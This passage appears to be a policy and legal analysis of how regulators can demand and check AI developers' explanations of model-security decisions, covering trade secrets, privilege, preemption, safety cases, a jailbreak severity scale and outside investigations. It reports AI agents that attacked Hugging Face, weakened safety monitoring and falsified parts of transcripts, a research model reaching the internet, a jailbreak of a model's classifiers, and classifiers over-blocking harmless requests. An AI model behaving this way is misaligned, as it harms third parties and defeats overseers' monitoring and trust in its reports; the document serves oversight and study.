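Developers keep their training methods, data and defences secret because competitors would copy them. xAI made this argument against AB 2013, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company said its datasets were valuable "precisely because they are not public".

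The Constitution gives companies no absolute right to withhold trade secrets from the government. It requires compensation when the government takes private property, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to sell pesticides. The Court considered what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so publishing data submitted in those years could be a taking. After 1978 the law allowed disclosure, and Monsanto knew this when it submitted its data, so disclosing that data was not a taking.

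On this reasoning, a legislature can avoid most claims for compensation by announcing the rules before developers hand over their information. The developer's position is stronger if the law demands secrets that predate the rules, or gives nothing in exchange. Massachusetts once required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand, which the state could then publish. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck the law down as a taking. The judges did not think permission to keep selling a lawful product in one state was a fair exchange for losing the secrecy of valuable recipes.

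A law that makes a developer publish its classifier's design could face the same objection. SB 53 largely avoids it by allowing redactions. A confidential report avoids it more fully, because showing a secret to an official who must keep it confidential does not end its secrecy.

Several laws protect confidential information that companies give to regulators. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without authority. The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information from public requests. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this exemption covers information that a business keeps private, at least when the government has assured the business that the information will stay private. The business does not have to prove that disclosure would cause it serious competitive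 harm.

These laws deter officials from leaking, but they do not stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into the agency. Developers can fairly ask how an agency will store their files before handing them over, but a court would be unlikely to accept the risk of a breach as a reason to withhold everything.

### Lawyers' investigations

After a serious incident, a company often asks lawyers to find out what happened, partly because their work may be privileged. The leading case is *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). A drug company's lawyers had questioned employees about possible bribes to foreign officials, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. The Supreme Court held that the privilege covered what employees had told the lawyers so that the company could get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. Investigators could still question the same employees.

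In an AI case, the developer could withhold its lawyers' interview notes and their memorandum on whether an escape had broken the law. It could not withhold the agents' logs or the original safety tests by sending copies to a lawyer. It would also have to say when staff first noticed the escape, even if they had already told the lawyers.

Technical reports are harder to classify, because a company needs them to repair its systems as well as to prepare for lawsuits. Federal courts disagree about how to treat a document with two purposes. The D.C. Circuit protects it if obtaining legal advice was one of the significant purposes. The Ninth Circuit, which includes San Francisco, where some developers are based, applies a stricter test that asks whether legal advice was the primary purpose.

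A technical report can lose legal protection even when lawyers commission it. After hackers stole Capital One customers' data in 2019, the bank's lawyers formally commissioned a security firm to investigate. But the bank already had a contract with that firm for the same kind of work, and it shared the report with regulators and dozens of employees. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have needed much the same report without any lawsuit.

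Most federal appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, hold that a company that shows a privileged report to the government gives up the privilege against private plaintiffs too. A developer that wanted to share such a report with the Commerce Department would have to consider that customers and state attorneys general might also read it.

Under a rule set by Congress, a bank that gives privileged material to its supervisor keeps the privilege against everyone else. An AI law could copy this rule with almost no harm to the public, since other investigators would still have the underlying facts.

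Legal privilege is narrower when the European Commission investigates. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010), the EU's highest court confirmed that it does not cover advice from in-house lawyers. It covers only independent lawyers entitled to practise in the European Economic Area, so a Californian law firm's memorandum may also be unprotected. The case concerned competition law, but the Commission could make the same argument under the AI Act. American developers may therefore have to give the Commission an analysis that they could lawfully withhold in California.

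### Federal displacement of state law

A developer facing a state law can also argue that the state has no power to legislate on the subject. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, a rule lawyers call preemption.

President Trump tried to encourage this argument with an executive order on 11 December 2025. He directed the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the department created it in January 2026. He told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones, and threatened some states' broadband funding.

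The order did not invalidate any state law. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) criticised news outlets for reporting that it had. A president can direct federal agencies, but only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress has given it, can displace state law. The communications commission would struggle to find such a power over AI models in statutes written mainly for telephone, radio and cable companies. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI.

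The Justice Department has backed a developer in at least one AI case, filing a statement in August 2026 in support of xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on software that makes fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The judge refused to suspend the ban in September, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the company appealed. The case shows that the department is willing to help developers against states, but it offers little evidence of how the department would treat laws on model security. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reports that a July proposal from the administration focused on Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

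Without a federal statute, a challenger would have to argue that one state is regulating the whole country's commerce. The Supreme Court made this difficult in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. SB 53 applies equally to developers inside and outside California, and several of the largest are based there.

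Congress could quickly change the law. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports. This ban would probably suspend much of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law. California's lawsuit against OpenAI might survive, because the state's laws on unfair competition and nuisance apply to every business. Congress does not appear to have passed this or any similar bill. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, as Lau and colleagues report.

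### From the safest demand to the most exposed

Congress could preempt any state requirement, however carefully written. Leaving that risk aside, American governments can obtain explanations in the following ways, starting with the hardest for a developer to challenge.

1. **Voluntary undertakings.** A developer cannot easily sue over a promise it chose to make. This changes if officials extracted the promise by threatening something they had no power to do.
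2. **Subpoenas for existing records and facts.** *Morton Salt* supports them, companies cannot claim the privilege against self-incrimination, and a judge can narrow a demand that goes too far.
3. **Confidential incident reports.** They describe past events in the developer's own operations, so they raise few free-speech or trade-secret problems.
4. **Confidential safety cases.** They contain opinions, which *NetChoice v. Bonta* makes riskier to demand. The government's position is better if the law also sets a security standard for the opinions to address.
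5. **Published facts and existing policies.** *Sanchez* and *X Corp.* both suggest that states can require these, but xAI's appeal is still open, and a developer must be able to redact its secrets.
6. **Examiners with a right to enter.** Without a warrant, they need the developer's consent or a detailed inspection scheme, and no American legislature has yet written one for AI.
7. **Published judgements about risk.** The Ninth Circuit has held that California's climate version is probably unconstitutional. A state would have to persuade judges that AI risk assessments are more factual, or that its need for them is much greater.
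8. **Export restrictions on a model's ordinary use.** These rest on a doubtful reading of what an export is. Yet Congress exempted export decisions from most court review, so the method with the weakest legal basis is also one of the hardest to challenge in time.

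## What an explanation must contain and how a regulator can check it

When a court upholds a demand for an explanation, the regulator, not the court, has to judge whether the explanation is adequate. To do that, the regulator needs to know what a full explanation contains and have some way to test it.

### The parts of an adequate explanation

An adequate explanation of a model-security decision covers the threat, the options, the evidence, the remaining risk, who decided, and what would change the decision. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 illustrate each of these.

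The developer first has to say what it was trying to prevent, in terms more specific than "cyberattacks", which is too vague to test. After Fable 5 returned to the market, Anthropic published a list of what its classifiers should block, in four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power supply, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk uses, such as developing exploits, are also part of security professionals' daily work. Low-risk uses include finding flaws that other tools can already find, and benign uses include debugging. An official can pick an item from the list and test whether the model does it.

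Anthropic could also have launched Fable 5 with a narrower safety margin, offered it only to vetted users as it did with Mythos 5, or delayed the launch. If its explanation covers only the option it chose, a regulator can't compare that option with the alternatives.

The evidence should include test results and enough detail about the method for someone else to repeat the tests. The developer should also say what it still expects to go wrong. Anthropic warned that people would find jailbreaks, but it did not estimate how often a harmful one would succeed or how much damage it might do.

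A regulator also needs to know whom to question. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. A regulator who knows this can ask whether management overruled its advisers. The procedure may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In its June account of Fable 5, Anthropic does not name anyone who approved the safety margin.

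Finally, the developer should say in advance what would change its decision. Anthropic, for example, expects to keep blocking high-risk uses until it can better limit them to people it knows to be legitimate. If it instead opened them to everyone, a regulator could cite that condition and ask what had changed.

### Safety cases

A safety case arranges most of these parts into an argument for a main claim about one system in one use, for example that selling Fable 5 to the public doesn't give attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere. The main claim depends on narrower claims that the classifiers catch dangerous requests, that getting around them is difficult, that monitoring finds the people who succeed, and that nobody can steal the weights and run the model without safeguards. The developer supports each claim with evidence and states its assumptions.

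This structure would have helped in June. Amazon's finding was evidence against one claim, that the classifiers are difficult to get around. Officials and Anthropic could then have argued about whether the top-level claim still held.

But the company that writes a safety case usually wants permission to go ahead, and may look mainly for evidence in its own favour. In 2006, a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the danger. A sound safety case can also leave out the options the developer rejected, so a regulator that wants to know about them has to ask.

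OpenAI's early guidelines for safety cases in AI training cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents of model misbehaviour. The company described its own procedure in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises it. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the release.

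Internal use is a large step because the model can then reach the internet, staff messages and OpenAI's own source code. Before allowing it, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend and how easily monitors can spot misbehaviour. In some tests it checks for particular failures, and in others it replays records of earlier coding work to see what the new model does. Before a public release, the company runs more evaluations and automated attacks, publishes the results, and reviews the alerts from internal use. Outsiders also test the most capable models.

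OpenAI's account describes the threat at each stage and who oversees the decisions. To judge a particular release, a regulator would also need that model's results, the thresholds it had to meet, and any disagreement among the reviewers.

OpenAI says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. When a research model gained limited internet access on 20 September, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours. The 35-second figure doesn't include the time before the order is given, so a regulator should also ask how long the company takes to give it.

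### The jailbreak severity scale

A safety case for Fable 5 would need some way to say how much a jailbreak matters. The draft scale from Anthropic and its partners, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor adds up four scores:

- **Capability gain** beyond tools that are already available.
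- **Breadth** across targets and offensive tasks. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** for someone who already knows the technique.
- **Discoverability.** A public technique gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. The assessor may raise that level, for example if there is no quick fix, but may not lower it.

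Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding the flaw then, when nothing else could, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. The model does the same thing in both cases, so an assessor has to record the date and the tools used for comparison.

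Anthropic published the scale as an early draft in the summer and still described it that way in late November. 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, measures severity differently. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a technique from 0 to 10 based on how many models and vendors it affects, how many subjects it works for, and how dangerous the output is. A technique that works on every company's models could therefore score highly on 0DIN's scale and still be CJS-0.

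The published facts about Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 suggest these scores:

| Measure | Published facts | Likely score | Where the parties would disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker public models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested produced the same exploit demonstration | Zero | Officials could argue for scoring what the technique might obtain from a harder target |
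| Breadth | Fable 5 identified several flaws and wrote exploit code for one | Low | Anthropic calls the technique narrow, but has published no tests of it on other offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | An outside expert who read Amazon's report said the researchers asked ordinary defenders' questions; the number of attempts is unpublished | Uncertain, perhaps high | Anthropic could reply that a demonstration is far from a working attack |
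| Discoverability | Amazon reported the technique privately | Zero or low | Officials could say that others would soon think of such ordinary questions |

On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the other three scores don't count. They would count if officials could justify even one point for capability gain. The June dispute therefore depends largely on whether to score what Amazon obtained or what its technique could have obtained. The draft favours Anthropic because it measures how far "a single successful jailbreak" takes an attacker. Mowshowitz's proposed test on a flaw that only Mythos could exploit would provide the missing evidence.

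Anthropic's list of uses puts exploit development in the high-risk category, which the classifiers are supposed to block, yet Anthropic said that Amazon had reached only into the safety margin. Anthropic can fairly answer that the code adds little danger because its small Haiku model can write it. A regulator should still ask why the original classifiers let the code through.

AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* criticizes developers for grading jailbreak reports themselves, using opaque criteria. Publishing the criteria makes the grading more transparent, but the result still depends on who compares the model with others. In June Anthropic published the only such comparison, so officials who doubted it needed one of their own.

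### What "over 99%" means

Anthropic did not say how many attempts lay behind its claim that the new classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

If a classifier misses a fraction *p* of attempts, the chance that it stops *n* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a tester who sees no misses in *n* attempts can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 attempts without a miss.

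One miss raises the number to about 475, and two raise it to about 630. Anthropic probably saw some misses, since it said the model might still provide information in a very small fraction of cases, though not enough to help an attacker. A company that stopped 992 out of 1,000 attempts could truthfully report stopping over 99%, but its true miss rate might be as high as 1.4%.

The calculation assumes that the test attempts resemble real ones. Running one prompt 300 times shows very little about whether a reworded version would succeed. Attackers also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless monitoring caught them first.

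The other calculation concerns harmless requests. If, for illustration, one request in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier blocks 1% of harmless ones, then out of 10,000 requests it blocks about 100 harmless ones and at most one harmful one. About 99% of the requests it blocks are therefore harmless, even if it catches every harmful one.

Anthropic gave no rate for the harmless coding requests that its new classifier flags. Users had already complained about refusals when the model first launched, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. A regulator that asks only about missed attacks gives the developer a reason to block too much, since a classifier that refuses everything has a perfect score. It should therefore ask Anthropic:

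- How many attempts did you test, how many got through, and what did the model provide in those cases?
- Who wrote the prompts, how much did they differ, and had you used any of them to train the classifier?
- Could the testers change their approach after each refusal?
- How well does the classifier stop other techniques that aim at the same behaviour?
- What share of harmless requests did you block before and after the change?
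- What did users receive when the classifier blocked them?

The last question matters because blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, which, according to Anthropic, could find the same flaws and produce the same exploit demonstration. Unless that model's safeguards also block the request, the user might still get much the same answer. This supports Anthropic's view that the original finding was minor, but it also means that a request described as "blocked" may still have been answered.

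### Who can check the answers

Government testers could answer most of those questions themselves. They can write prompts that the developer has never seen, adapt them after each refusal, and compare the results with those of other models. For Fable 5, the public has only Anthropic's summary of CAISI's tests. Testing can show that a classifier misses too much, but not which alternatives the company rejected or how many employees can copy the weights.

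Outside auditors can examine those matters if their contract lets them see the records. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. The testers sign confidentiality agreements and need OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI offers them payment that doesn't depend on their findings, and some decline it. In one case, OpenAI asked outsiders to review how it had estimated the worst misuse of a model whose weights it planned to publish. It recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others, which is a good example of explaining the options.

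The power to approve a tester's publications is a problem for the public but perhaps less of one for a regulator, because the extracts allow at least some disclosures that a law or court order requires. An agency with subpoena powers could therefore ask the tester for a report even if the tester is not allowed to publish it.

OpenAI has since given outsiders a larger role. In September it announced its support for California's two auditing bills. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first organisations that will work inside the company to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements cover disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Six companies have promised to hire auditors by 31 December. Those auditors could work under similar terms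 or much weaker ones, so officials should ask to see the contracts as well as the reports.

### METR's investigation

After an incident, a regulator needs to know what went wrong and why. The best example so far is the outside investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they studied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents’ actions and reasoning.

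The investigators had planned to stay for two days but returned twice, the second time because OpenAI offered them a fuller set of data after they said theirs was incomplete. An investigator on the premises can notice what is missing and ask for it, which is an advantage over written questions. Access to the agents' reasoning also helped the investigators judge why the agents attacked, which a record of actions alone might not have shown.

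However, OpenAI set the scope, choosing the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the seven questions. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned repairs. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the full account of what happened before and after the attack is in OpenAI's own report. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

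The investigators took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models because three people could not read so many long transcripts. They warned that the AI agents they used for the analysis were often unreliable. Readers on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, discussed a case in which an agent's summary of a transcript failed to make clear that the conduct it described was malicious and deceptive. The transcripts also needed checking, because agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of those the investigators evaluated.

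OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. They also disclose that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgements during drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

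The investigators published findings that embarrassed OpenAI and were open about their constraints, so one LessWrong commenter went a little too far in arguing that nobody should call such a report independent. But the commenter is right that investigators have an incentive to go easy on a company that can edit their report and refuse them access next time. A statute could remove that incentive. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, does not need an airline's invitation. An AI investigator with similar powers could choose its own questions and publish without the developer's approval.

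### Whistleblowers

Testers, auditors and investigators mostly look where they are told to look, but an employee can reveal that managers ignored a warning and left it out of the record. Whistleblowers are therefore especially useful for checking who made a decision and which options they considered. However, a regulator cannot control when whistleblowers come forward, and they may know only some of the facts, so their reports work best as a reason to demand particular documents.

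At OpenAI, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement, according to 日本時事新聞. The same group may have reviewed the decision that led to the incident. An employee who is overruled needs a way to raise the matter outside the company, and the protections in California and the EU's reporting channel reflect this need.

### Details that would help attackers

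An attacker learns little from Anthropic's list of blocked uses, but could use the prompts that its classifier misses if they were published. Publishing them would also raise the jailbreak's severity score, because the technique would become easier to find.

Officials who write their own tests and run them on the developer's premises don't need to collect many of these prompts. The public can still see the number of attempts, the number of misses and how often the classifier blocks harmless requests.

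Wijk and colleagues set a useful example for reports that contain secrets. Their private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations to protect its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased other passages and marked each paraphrase. A regulator should receive the private version so that it can judge whether the public one is fair.

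### Behaviour the developer cannot account for

Sometimes a developer doesn't know why its model behaved as it did. OpenAI said this about the agents that weakened its safety monitoring. A regulator that punished every such answer would encourage companies to invent a cause, so it should accept the answer and ask instead what exactly the model did, which causes the company has tested and ruled out, and what would prevent harm if the behaviour happened again tomorrow.

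A developer can answer the last question without understanding the model. OpenAI said in its November account that it cannot yet rely on a research model's good behaviour to prevent harm, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. A safety case can rest on those measures if the evidence for them doesn't assume that the model cooperates. OpenAI tests its isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is the right kind of evidence, but a failed attempt shows only that those models didn't find a way out.

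The regulator should still press the developer for a cause, because a fix that blocks one form of a behaviour may leave other forms in place. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst ones to find out what "motives" lay behind the behaviour and how training produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it.

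Investigators would need access to the model itself. After the July attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model that was mainly responsible and closed it to researchers, so METR's investigators could not run experiments on it. This was a sensible precaution, but it made the cause harder to find. A regulator could require developers to preserve any model involved in a serious incident and let vetted investigators run it in isolation.
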